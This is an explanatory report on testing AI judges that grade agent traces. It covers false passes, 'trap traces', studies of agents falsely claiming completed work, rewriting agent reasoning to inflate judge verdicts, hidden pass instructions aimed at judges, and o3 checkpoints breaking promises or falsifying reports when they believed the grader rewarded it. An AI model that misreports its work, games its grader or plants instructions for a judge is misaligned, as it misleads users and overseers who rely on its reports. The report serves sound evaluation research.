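# Testing AI judges with wrong but convincing agent traces, and keeping graders reliable over time

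## How AI judges grade the work of agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by using tools. It might search a database, click through a website, edit a file or send a payment, and it looks at the result of each action before choosing the next. Agents produce far more work than people can read, so developers leave much of the grading to a second language model, called the judge, which reads a record of the run and decides whether the agent did the job. Developers use these verdicts to score benchmarks, make release decisions and train new agents, so the judge's mistakes can affect all three.

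### A refund, step by step

Engineers call the record a transcript, a trajectory or a trace, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, treats the three words as synonyms. "Agent trace" is the term from here on. *Gaming the Judge* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, represents each step as an observation o, the reasoning r that the agent wrote, and the action a that it took. With the agent's final message added, a trace of K steps looks like this:

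(o₁, r₁, a₁), (o₂, r₂, a₂), …, (o_K, r_K, a_K), reply

Some parts of a trace are stronger evidence than others. Observations come from the environment, such as a database or a web page. The reasoning and the reply are the agent's own account of events, which may be false.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), for example, simulates an online shop's refund desk with a written procedure. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item, confirm eligibility before refunding any money, refund exactly the authorised amount, and make only claims that the observations support in its reply. If the customer is not eligible, the agent escalates the case instead. The trace below follows this procedure, with an invented customer and invented amounts.

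| Step | Observation | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana asks for a refund on order 417 | First confirm who she is | Fetch the customer record |
| 2 | The record matches Ana's email address | Now find the order | Look up order 417 |
| 3 | Headphones, €120, bought by Ana 12 days ago | The policy depends on the item | Read the refund policy |
| 4 | Refunds within 30 days, less a 10% restocking fee | Check before paying | Run the eligibility check |
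| 5 | Eligible; €108 authorised | Pay that amount | Refund €108 |
| 6 | Refund of €108 issued | Tell the customer | Send the reply |

The reply reads: "I have refunded €108 for your headphones, the price less the 10% restocking fee."

A judge gets the task, the procedure and some or all of this trace. The step-checking judge in Mohammadi's study returns five things: its written reasoning, whether the run is faulty, the first step that went wrong, the type of fault, and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. In a sound verdict on Ana's refund, the reasoning would be that each step follows the procedure and the payment equals the authorised amount, and the judge would report no fault with a confidence of perhaps 0.95. Other judges return less. Under one prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of judges, the judge writes an analysis of the trace and then TRUE or FALSE.

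Now suppose the agent skips the eligibility check, refunds the full €120, and writes, "I have confirmed that you are eligible and refunded the amount our policy allows." The reply is polite and complete but false. The trace contains no eligibility check, and the policy in step 4 deducts a fee. A trap trace is a trace like this one, with wrong work, a report that sounds successful, and evidence of the error that the judge could check.

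### Why a model does the grading

If a program can check the result, it usually should. Anthropic advises developers to use fixed checks where possible and models where necessary. The best-known fixed check for customer-service agents is in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated support conversations. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes it as a program that compares the final state of the database with a target state. Such a program could easily confirm that Ana's order shows a refund of €108, but it would be much harder for it to check whether the reply explained the fee clearly or promised her something the shop never agreed to.

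Database checks also have weaknesses. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that the check in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, uses the correct answer but covers only the outcome, not how the agent reached it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. In some of those tasks, the right response is to refuse a refund, which leaves the database unchanged, just as doing nothing does.

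Fixed rules also reject good work, especially when the answer is free text. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared expert labels for 1,302 web agent traces with the results of five benchmarks' official rules. One task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers in a full sentence fails, because the rule accepts only the exact string "Acadia National Park". Overall, the rules passed just 55.9% of the runs experts counted as successes.

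*ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, uses OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to grade 90 of its 100 tasks so that agents can answer in their own words. Many evaluations combine AI judges with programs. In an example from Anthropic, an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. One program confirms that the refund went through, and another inspects the tool calls for an identity check and a cap on the amount. A model then judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution, and based its answer on the policy it had fetched.

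The judge model is only one part of the system that produces the score. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) counts the rubric and the prompt template as parts of the system under test. The surrounding software is also a part, since it selects the portion of the trace that reaches the judge (the judge's view) and turns the judge's text into a score. Small choices in that code are easy to miss. Mohammadi's software, for example, would have recorded an unreadable answer as a clean run, though none of the 2,000 verdicts triggered the rule. "Grader" here means the whole system of model, prompt, rubric and software, and a change to any of them can change verdicts.

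### Two errors and two rates

A judge that returns pass or fail can make two kinds of error. It gives a false pass when it passes a trace in which the agent failed, such as the one with the €120 refund. It raises a false alarm when it fails a correct trace, as it would if it rejected the €108 refund because Ana had paid €120.

Papers use "false positive" for either error. Mohammadi sets the judge to look for faults, so a false positive is a clean run that the judge flagged. In *Gaming the Judge* and *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the positive verdict is success, so a false positive is a failed run that the judge passed. A reader who compares false-positive rates across papers can therefore mistake one error for the other. From here on, this report uses the plain names instead of "false positive", whatever the original paper called the error.

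False passes and false alarms tend to have different causes. In the mobile-agent study, false passes happen when the screen only resembles the goal, when the agent finished only part of the task, or when the judge overlooks a condition such as "cheapest". False alarms happen when the judge relies too much on the last screenshot, or when the agent made a real change that wasn't visible.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge's accuracy with two probabilities, q₁ for the chance that the judge passes correct work and q₀ for the chance that it fails wrong work.

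| | Judge passes it | Judge fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work | right, with chance q₁ | false alarm, with chance 1 − q₁ |
| Wrong work | false pass, with chance 1 − q₀ | right, with chance q₀ |

If θ is the true share of correct traces, the share that the judge will pass, on average, is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The first term counts correct work that the judge accepts, and the second counts wrong work that it accepts. With the illustrative values that Lee and colleagues use, q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, an agent that truly succeeds half the time scores 60%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 84%. The raw score is too high for weak agents and too low for strong ones. With these values, the two errors cancel only when the true success rate is 75%.

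The judge's errors also shrink the measured differences between agents, multiplying them by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.6 here. An agent that improves from 50% to 60% appears to improve from 60% to 66%. Developers who know q₀ and q₁ can invert the formula to estimate the true success rate from the judge's scores. This is one form of re-anchoring, which means checking a judge's scores against human labels and correcting them where possible.

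### What depends on the verdict

The most visible use of AI judges is scoring agents for benchmark tables. On WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites, the experts in the study by Lù and colleagues found that an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded 42.3% of the time and one built on Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. A GPT-4o judge reading the same runs put them at 50.0% and 52.6%, overrating both agents and reversing their order. If q₁ and q₀ were the same for both agents, and q₀ + q₁ were above 1, the formula above would preserve their order on average. The reversal was therefore due either to chance or to the judge being more lenient with one agent than with the other.

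Developers also use verdicts to decide what to release. Anthropic recommends running automated evaluations on every agent change and model upgrade, as a first line of defence before the changes reach users. According to Mohammadi, developers often decide whether to release a tool-using agent based on a judgement of only the customer's request and the final reply. Ana's two refunds show why this is risky, since both replies sound fine.

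A false pass probably does the most harm during training. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If a judge rewards work that merely looks finished, training will produce more of it. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes judges as the source of reward for tasks too ambiguous for fixed rules, and lists their robustness under sustained training as an open problem. Some designers limit the judge's influence on the reward. In *Learning What to Change* (2026), which trains agents for education, program checks supply 70% of the reward and a judge 30%, and the whole reward falls to zero if the agent commits a critical violation.

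*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the judge while keeping the rubric fixed produced meaningfully different trained models. Developers also use judges to pick successful traces for a new agent to imitate. The most precise model judge that Lù and colleagues tested was again GPT-4o, and 69.8% of the traces it passed were successful. Roughly three in ten of the examples it selected would therefore have shown the new agent a failed attempt.

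### What agreement with people leaves open

The standard way to show that an AI judge is reliable is to have people grade a sample of the same work and report how often the judge agrees with them. Recent agreement rates are high. In *SlackBench* (2026), which tests agents on collaborative software projects, GPT-5.4 as judge matched human reviewers on 95.8% of its verdicts for one agent. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) reports 96% agreement over 941 decisions on work by Claude Opus 4.8, and two runs of its judge disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the human.

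For GPT-6.1 Sol, *ShellBench* gives 89.9% agreement on individual grading criteria and, more usefully, splits the errors. The judge passed 12 of the 76 criteria that people failed, and failed 16 of the 202 that people passed. That is 16% against 8%. (The researchers sampled partly by the judge's own verdict, so these shares are not clean estimates of 1 − q₀ and 1 − q₁.)

A judge's agreement rate depends heavily on the mix of traces in the sample. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, collected 9,876 τ²-bench traces from eight model families, of which 8,146 succeeded according to the database. A judge that passed every trace without reading it would agree with the database 82% of the time. Of the 1,730 failures, Advani classed 616 as false successes, in which the agent claims to have completed something that the database does not show. In one example, an airline agent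 tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but no such refund exists. A judge that wrongly passed all 616 false successes but graded every other trace correctly would still agree with the database 94% of the time, close to the figures that benchmark builders now report as reassurance.

Some judges do little better than guessing at telling false successes from true ones. Advani tested five (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) and measured how often each rated a random false success as more suspect than a random true one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best result under any prompt was 0.64. All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer judges may well do better, but their agreement with people on ordinary traces can't show whether they do. *Gaming the Judge* tested nine judges from 2024 and 2025. Most had similar accuracy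 on unaltered traces, but the nine differed markedly in how many extra false passes they gave after the researchers rewrote the agent's reasoning to sound more successful. Dev and colleagues say that agreement on small human-labelled sets offers "limited assurance" about how a judge will respond to realistic variations in its input.

### Regression testing

Software engineers have long used regression testing for a related problem. They keep a set of tests with known correct results and rerun it whenever they change the program, to catch regressions, which are things that used to work and no longer do. These tests are not a good measure of a program's overall quality, but because they stay the same, a new failure points to the latest change.

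Anthropic distinguishes between capability and regression evaluations for agents. Capability evaluations contain tasks the agent still struggles with, so scores should start low. Regression evaluations contain tasks it already handles, so scores should stay near 100%, and any drop signals a fault. Tasks move from capability to regression evaluations as the agent masters them.

The grader that scores an agent can itself be faulty. Anthropic gives the example of CORE-Bench, a benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher then found ambiguous tasks, tasks that no one could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After repairs, and with a less restrictive setup for the agent, the model scored 95%. To catch such faults early, a team can run regression tests on the grader, using stored traces whose correct verdicts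 the team already knows.

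## What makes a trace a trap

A stored trace is a fair test of a judge only if a careful reader could reach the right verdict from what the judge receives. It should also be a trace that a careless reader would get wrong, or even poor judges will pass the test. Trap traces meet both demands because three things are true of them:

1. The work is wrong by a standard that does not depend on the judge.
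2. The trace presents the work as successful.
3. The judge's view contains evidence of the error.

The agent's motives don't affect whether a trace is a trap, because an agent that misreads a policy can leave the same trace as one that invents a result.

### Ana's refund with one condition missing

In the faulty version of Ana's refund, the agent skipped the eligibility check and paid €120 instead of €108, but its reply claimed it had confirmed her eligibility and paid what the policy allowed. This is a trap for a judge that reads the whole trace. The table below shows variations on this case, each with one change.

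| What changes | The new test | What a pass would show |
|---|---|---|
| The work is right | The agent runs the check and pays €108. The reply stays the same. | The judge is correct. |
| The agent admits the error | The agent pays €120 and writes, "I skipped a check and refunded too much. A colleague needs to correct this." | The judge missed an open admission. |
| The evidence is out of view | The agent pays €120 and sends the original reply, but the judge receives only Ana's request and that reply. | Nothing about the judge's ability to check. |

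The second row is an honest failure. A few of these are useful in a test suite as easy cases, but they don't test whether a judge checks claims, because it can grade them correctly by reading one sentence.

The last row shows an easy mistake to make when building a test. The agent's reply would also be true, word for word, of the correct run, so a judge that receives only the request and the reply gets the same input in both cases and will pass both with the same probability, s. In the notation of Lee and colleagues, q₁ = s and 1 − q₀ = s, so q₀ + q₁ − 1 = 0, and the verdicts carry no information about the work. A strict judge would look more accurate than a lenient one on the faulty run, even though neither could tell it from the correct run.

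Whether a trace is a trap therefore depends on which parts of it the judge model sees. If a grader sends the model only the reply, its false pass on the €120 refund still costs the shop money, but a better model wouldn't fix the error because the software has to send more of the trace.

Evidence can also be something missing from the trace. The only sign that the agent skipped the eligibility check is that the check isn't there. Its absence counts as evidence only if the judge has every step, because software that trims long traces might have removed the check. The wrong amount is firmer evidence, but to see it the judge has to combine the price, the restocking fee and the payment, which are in three different steps.

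Some traces can fool a judge without being traps. A web page or a reply may contain a hidden instruction telling the judge to return a pass. This tests whether the judge obeys what it reads, and the agent's work may still be good. Other attacks earn passes with replies that contain no real answer, so the judge has no claim to check.

### Right results reached the wrong way

Suppose the agent skips the eligibility check but pays Ana exactly €108. She was eligible, so the database ends up correct. A judge grading the outcome should pass this run, but one grading the procedure should fail it, so whoever labels the trace has to say which standard applies. Under the refund procedure Mohammadi used, the run is faulty.

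Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such runs corrupt successes, and they found a great many. They had GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 attempt τ-bench's airline and retail tasks four times each. A GPT-5 judge then read the conversations with the company's policy and the benchmark's own task information beside them. It checked six things separately: whether the agent's actions followed the policy, whether it stated the policy correctly, whether it did what it claimed to have done, whether it reported data accurately, whether it respected the customer's wishes, and whether it answered the customer's questions. If U is 1 for a run that the benchmark counts as a success and 0 otherwise, and each check I is also worth 1 or 0, the stricter score is

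U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆

A single violation cancels the success. This rule removed about 27% of GPT-5's successes and 76–78% of Mistral's. In retail, Mistral's success rate fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi's from 61% to 27%, putting Kimi ahead.

How alarming this is depends on the violation. An unneeded transfer to a human agent wastes a little time. In a worse case, Kimi booked the right flights but told the customer that one of them left at 5:00 PM, when the tool had returned 23:00. A real customer would have waited six hours at the airport. The run still earned full marks because the database was correct, which makes it a trap for any grader that is supposed to judge what agents tell customers.

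Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs the judge flagged as corrupt and confirmed 124 of them. They didn't do the same for the runs it cleared, so nobody knows how many violations it missed.

### Faulty answer keys

One of those airline runs also shows how the first condition can go wrong. The customer, Sophia Taylor, asks to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't let her cancel. GPT-5 refuses but offers her a new booking that the policy does allow, and she accepts. The software simulating her ends the conversation in that same message, before GPT-5 can book anything, and the run passes because the database hasn't changed. If GPT-5 had made the booking, the database check would have failed the run, and a judge that accepted the booking would have been recorded as giving a false pass.

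Such errors are not rare. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the original benchmark's 50 airline tasks. The curators dropped the rest for problems such as wrong passenger details, dates in the past, and answer keys that require cancellations the policy forbids. *𝜏³-Bench*, from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, corrects wrong expected actions in the existing airline, retail and telecom tasks. It was released on 18 March 2026, according to Barres, τ²-bench's first author.

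The test still needs an independent standard, because a judge scored against its own labels would always be right. But before a trace goes into a test suite as a trap, someone should read it and confirm that the mistake is in the agent's work and not in the answer key.

### False successes that nobody planted

Researchers can make trap traces by planting a fault in a correct run, or by rewriting the agent's reasoning, as *Gaming the Judge* did. Agents also produce them on their own, and Advani's study of false success, which supplied the 9,876 τ²-bench traces discussed earlier, shows how often this happens.

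The database check separated the 1,730 failures from the successes. Advani then sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's closing message. Phrases such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set" counted as claims of completion, while "I cannot", "shall I proceed" and mentions of a transfer to a human counted as signs of an honest failure. Advani labeled a run a false success if its message contained only claims of completion, an honest failure if it contained only signs of honest failure, and ambiguous if it contained both or neither.

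The rule is crude because it doesn't check whether the action the agent claimed is the one that went wrong. If Ana's agent had written "Your refund of €120 has been processed", that sentence would be true, but the rule would still count a false success because the run as a whole failed. The run would also still be a trap, since it presents wrong work as finished. Even so, human annotators who read 200 of the failures, half from each main group, agreed with the rule on 91.5% of them. GPT-5, given the same traces and definitions, agreed with the human labels on 83.5%.

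The last three columns give shares of the failures in each domain.

| Domain | Traces | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

Across all runs, including successful ones, about one in ten airline and retail conversations ended in a false success. In telecom, only 15 of more than 4,000 did. Only in telecom can the simulated customer also act on the system and see its state, and Advani suggests that this independent check may suppress false claims. This is only a hypothesis, since it rests on one domain and 15 cases. The share of failures that were false successes also varied greatly by agent model. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

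Advani's second source is AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to handle email, payments, shopping and other everyday apps. An AppWorld agent can finish by recording "success" or "fail" in a database, so Advani didn't need to interpret its wording. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent recorded "success". That share isn't comparable with the 36% on τ²-bench. Advani left out runs that stopped without recording anything and two agent designs that never record a failure. The underlying models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old.

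Newer agents also report work they haven't done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, large sets of files to review. In one task, the agent had to decide whether to release a payments service with 221 files. A program checked the tool output and counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The researchers designed the tasks to require long, tedious reading, so these rates don't apply to agent work in general.

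Their runs raise two problems for the definition. First, an agent that says nothing about the files it skipped hasn't lied outright, but a user who asked for a full review will assume they got one. It seems right to count this as presenting the work as successful, perhaps under its own label. Second, to find the evidence, a judge would have to compare a list of 221 files with every tool call in the trace. The third condition holds, but a judge that fails such a test may have lost count rather than trusted the agent's report. A program could do the comparison better. Smyth and colleagues used one, and gave their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, the finished list of opened files so that it only had to classify the agent's report.

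### How well judges spotted them

Advani tested judges on about 300 τ²-bench traces, split roughly evenly between false successes, true successes and honest failures. Each judge said whether the agent had completed the task and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. Advani combined the two into a suspicion score, so "completed" with a confidence of 0.9 scored 0.1, and "not completed" with the same confidence scored 0.9.

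The study reports the results as AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Pick a threshold and flag every trace with a suspicion score above it. Then plot the share of false successes flagged against the share of true successes flagged. Lowering the threshold step by step draws a curve from (0, 0), where the judge flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. AUROC is the area under that curve, and it equals the chance that a random false success gets a higher score than a random true success, with ties counting half:

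AUROC = P(S_false > S_true) + ½ P(S_false = S_true)

Suppose three false successes score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and two true successes score 0.3 and 0.1. The false success scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one false and one true success, all except 0.2 against 0.3, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the judge tends to rank the two groups the wrong way round.

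Advani tried five prompts on each judge. Three included the full trace, either alone, with a checklist of things to verify, or with an instruction to go through it turn by turn. The fourth left out the agent's final reply, and the fifth included only the customer's requests and the tool records. Three of the judges also got the benchmark's answer key, with the expected actions and the evaluation criteria.

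| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| No final reply | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| No agent text | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| Answer key | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |

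No AUROC exceeds 0.65. With about 100 traces in each group, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so most of the differences between prompts could be noise. Sonnet 4.5 did better than chance, but it's hard to be sure that the others did.

Advani argues that judges take confident closing language as a sign of completion. As evidence, the study compares false successes with honest failures. The AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30 across all 25 combinations of judge and prompt, so the judges found the honest failure more suspect in roughly 70–82% of pairs.

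That result is less damning than it sounds, because a judge could correctly fail every trace in both groups and still score well below 0.5 here. All the traces were failures, and an agent that admits failure gives the judge a very good reason to be confident. The pattern also persisted when Advani removed the final reply, and even when no agent text remained, so closing language can't be the whole explanation. Honest failures probably look more like failures in their tool records too, for instance when the agent calls the tool that transfers a customer to a human.

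### Is a simple classifier really better?

Advani recommends that developers use small trained classifiers to detect false success instead of relying on judges. The classifiers count words and pairs of words, give more weight to the rarer ones, and learn which are associated with false success. One reached an AUROC of 0.83 on τ²-bench tasks absent from the training data, and the figure on AppWorld was 0.95. The classifiers are also thousands of times faster than a judge.

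To check whether the τ²-bench classifiers had simply relearned the phrases behind the labels, Advani trained them on traces without the closing message, and the AUROC fell only from 0.934 to 0.924. A bigger problem is that the classifiers learned from labelled traces from the same benchmark, while the judges got no examples. When Advani trained classifiers on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, the average AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.70, not far above Sonnet 4.5's 0.64. Adding 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's AUROC to 0.83. Most of the classifiers' advantage over the judges therefore seems to come from having labels for the domain being tested.

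The study's most striking practical claim is that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. If people review the most suspect 10% of traces, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the judge 13%. But the published figures imply that the two faced very different samples. Precision is the share of flagged traces that really are false successes, and recall is the share of false successes that get flagged, so

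share of false successes in the sample = precision × share flagged ÷ recall

This gives 0.50 × 0.10 ÷ 0.72, or about 7%, for the classifier and 0.58 × 0.10 ÷ 0.13, or about 45%, for the judge. When 45% of a sample is false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of the sample can catch at most 22% of them. The judge's 13% is still poor, but it isn't directly comparable to the classifier's 72%.

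The AppWorld test is even less informative about judges. They saw only the sequence of calls, such as a request to read a shopping cart, and under one prompt they didn't know what the task was. That breaks the third condition. The sample also contained only false successes and honest failures, so the right answer to "did the agent complete the task?" was always no. A judge that always answered no with the same confidence would score exactly 0.5. The best result, GPT-4o's 0.54, doesn't show whether judges can detect false success.

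Even on τ²-bench, the false successes may not all have been traps for the judges. The prompts included the conversation but didn't mention the company's policy, so a judge couldn't know, for example, that a refund broke it. Most prompts also limited the answer to a single line with the verdict and confidence, so GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.5 and Llama couldn't reason in writing. And some of τ²-bench's expected actions were wrong, so a few of the false successes may have been correct work.

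The results from the answer-key prompt best answer these objections. The prompt gave three judges a description of what the agent should have done, and Sonnet 4.5 still scored only 0.632, so missing information can't explain much of that low score. On this evidence, developers shouldn't trust any of the five judges to catch false successes when the judge is asked a single question about completion.

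Cao and colleagues got much better results from GPT-5 on a related task, where 124 of its 131 flags were confirmed. Their judge was a different model, could see the policy, and answered six narrow questions instead of one broad one. Any of these differences might explain the better result, and the two studies measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

### Why agents report success they haven't had

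Some false reports are plain mistakes. The Kimi run that turned 23:00 into 5:00 PM seems to have botched the conversion from the 24-hour clock. Smyth and colleagues describe agents that approved a mathematical proof with a planted error. In their reports, the agents restated the faulty step correctly, as though they had recognised a familiar argument and stopped checking the written proof. Extra reasoning doesn't always help. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of false success on τ²-bench, and Advani found that it tended to reason that an action should have worked when it could have checked whether it had.

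Training may also teach agents to do this. A long or tedious task takes much more effort to do than an easy one, but reporting it as done still takes little. If the grader can't tell whether the work was done, a report that admits a gap may get a lower reward than one that hides it. Smyth and colleagues suggest this might explain their results but did not test it. They note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

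More worryingly, a model might learn to work out what its grader wants and do that, whatever its developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking. It's hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. The researchers therefore gave two copies of the same model different beliefs about the grader by training each on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If the copies then behave differently, the difference must come from these beliefs.

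The models were checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the main effect was that it broke its promise less often when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues saw the same pattern in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

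These were unreleased versions of an old model, and neither test measured false claims of completion in ordinary agent work. The results still make the training explanation more plausible, because the model became more sensitive to its grader as training went on. If an agent's honesty depends on what it believes the grader rewards, traps collected under one grader may be a poor sample of the false successes it would produce under another.

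## When only the agent's account changes

Advani's false successes show that judges often pass failed work, but not why. A run that ends with a confident claim may also have a subtle error or an unusually long record, and either could explain the verdict. Measuring the effect of the agent's words requires keeping the work fixed and changing only the words. *Gaming the Judge* reports an experiment that does this, along with a simpler case study that suggested the problem.

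### Two agents with equal success

In the case study, the researchers ran two agents on 50 web tasks involving booking, shopping and navigation. Both agents used GPT-5 mini and differed only in their instructions about reasoning. One had to describe its situation plainly and report problems, while the other had to write confidently and treat problems as minor.

The two agents succeeded at nearly the same rate, but the judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate. GLM-4.1V's estimate was 19.6 percentage points above the true rate and GPT-4o's was 22.9 points above it, an error of roughly ten tasks in 50.

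The case study can't prove that the wording was responsible. An agent writes its reasoning while it works, so the instructions may also have changed what it did. Two agents can succeed equally often and still fail in different ways, and the confident agent's failures may have been harder to spot.

### Rewriting a finished trace

The main experiment avoids this problem by starting from finished traces. The judge sees each original trace T and a copy T̃, which keeps every observation and action but replaces each piece of reasoning r with a rewritten one, r̃:

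T̃ = (o₁, r̃₁, a₁), …, (o_K, r̃_K, a_K)

Claude Sonnet 4 did the rewriting. It was instructed to use only what the agent had seen up to each step and to end every rewritten passage with the original action. The agent's final answer was part of its last action, so that stayed the same too. In Ana's case, only the reasoning column would change. The agent would still skip the eligibility check, pay €120 and send her the same reply.

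Rewriting only the agent's account doesn't change the correct verdict, because the agent's actions are the same. If a judge passes many more failed traces after the rewrite, the new wording must be the cause, since nothing else in the judge's input is different.

This argument applies only to a systematic change across verdicts, because judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical input. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol judged the same code changes twice and repeated their earlier verdicts 92%, 89% and 91% of the time, respectively. Changes in the online services between the two rounds may have caused some of the disagreement. Random changes in verdicts should roughly cancel out over hundreds of traces, while an effect of the wording should push verdicts in one direction.

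### Style and content

The researchers tried five kinds of rewrite. Two changed only the style of the reasoning, and three changed its content.

| Type | Rewrite | What it does | What Ana's agent might do in its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Confidence | Makes the agent sound capable and decisive | Express certainty about how it is handling the refund |
| Style | Apparent care | Adds deliberation before each action | Weigh each step at length |
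| Content | Invented progress | Describes achievements that never happened | Describe an eligibility check that it never ran |
| Content | Blamed environment | Invents outside obstacles | Blame a slow system for the missing check |
| Content | Redefined task | Presents the actions as serving a slightly different goal | Treat the task as calming an unhappy customer |

The style rewrites could not add new claims about what had happened. The redefined-task rewrite also could not invent facts, but the researchers count it as a content rewrite because it misrepresents what the user asked for.

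In practice, style and content are harder to separate. A confident rewrite may keep every fact and still make an admission of failure sound like an achievement.

### Where the labels came from

The experiment used 800 traces from 659 web tasks. Three hundred of the traces came from AgentRewardBench, the expert-labelled collection by Lù and colleagues. The researchers collected the other 500 with agents built on Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama 405B, and GPT-5 labelled them by reading the unaltered traces.

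One person checked 50 tasks, and GPT-5 agreed with that person on all of them. The paper also gives precision and recall for two weaker labelling models on the same tasks, and those figures are possible only if two or four of the 50 traces were positive cases, presumably successes. The perfect agreement is therefore mostly evidence that GPT-5 recognises failure, and very few of the tasks tested whether it recognises success.

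The published error rates imply that 440 of the 800 traces were labeled as successes and 360 as failures. Even if all 300 AgentRewardBench traces were labeled as successes, at least 140 of the 500 new ones must have been too. That is a far higher share than in the 50 checked by hand. If GPT-5 wrongly marked some successful runs as failures, a judge that correctly passed them would appear to give false passes.

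Expert labels also contain errors. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 of AgentRewardBench's better-looking successes and judged 8 to be failures. In one, the task was to find a product whose image showed a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose a product with a mobile screenshot.

Wrong labels make it less certain how many of the changed verdicts were new mistakes, but they can't explain why the verdicts changed, because each trace kept the same label before and after the rewrite.

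### Three measures of the change

Let J be the judge's verdict and F the false pass rate, the share of failed traces that the judge passes. *Gaming the Judge* reports three quantities:

verdict flip rate = P(J(T̃) = pass | J(T) = fail)

absolute change = F(T̃) − F(T)

relative change = (F(T̃) − F(T)) ÷ F(T)

The verdict flip rate is the share of "fail" verdicts that become "pass" after the rewrite. The paper describes it as the rate at which correct verdicts are reversed, but the formula as written would also count "fail" verdicts on successful traces.

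A noisy judge can have a high flip rate without responding to the wording. If a judge ignores its input and passes failed traces at random 30% of the time, a second run on the same traces will change about 30% of its original "fail" verdicts to "pass". About as many verdicts will change the other way, so the false pass rate will stay at about 30%. The paper gives no flip rate for reruns on unaltered traces, so the change in the false pass rate is the safer measure.

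For GPT-4o, noise clearly wasn't the main cause. When the rewrite invented progress, its flip rate was 41.8% and its false pass rate rose by 27.3 points. If both figures cover the 360 failed traces, about 124 verdicts changed from fail to pass and only about 26 changed from pass to fail.

### How far the verdicts moved

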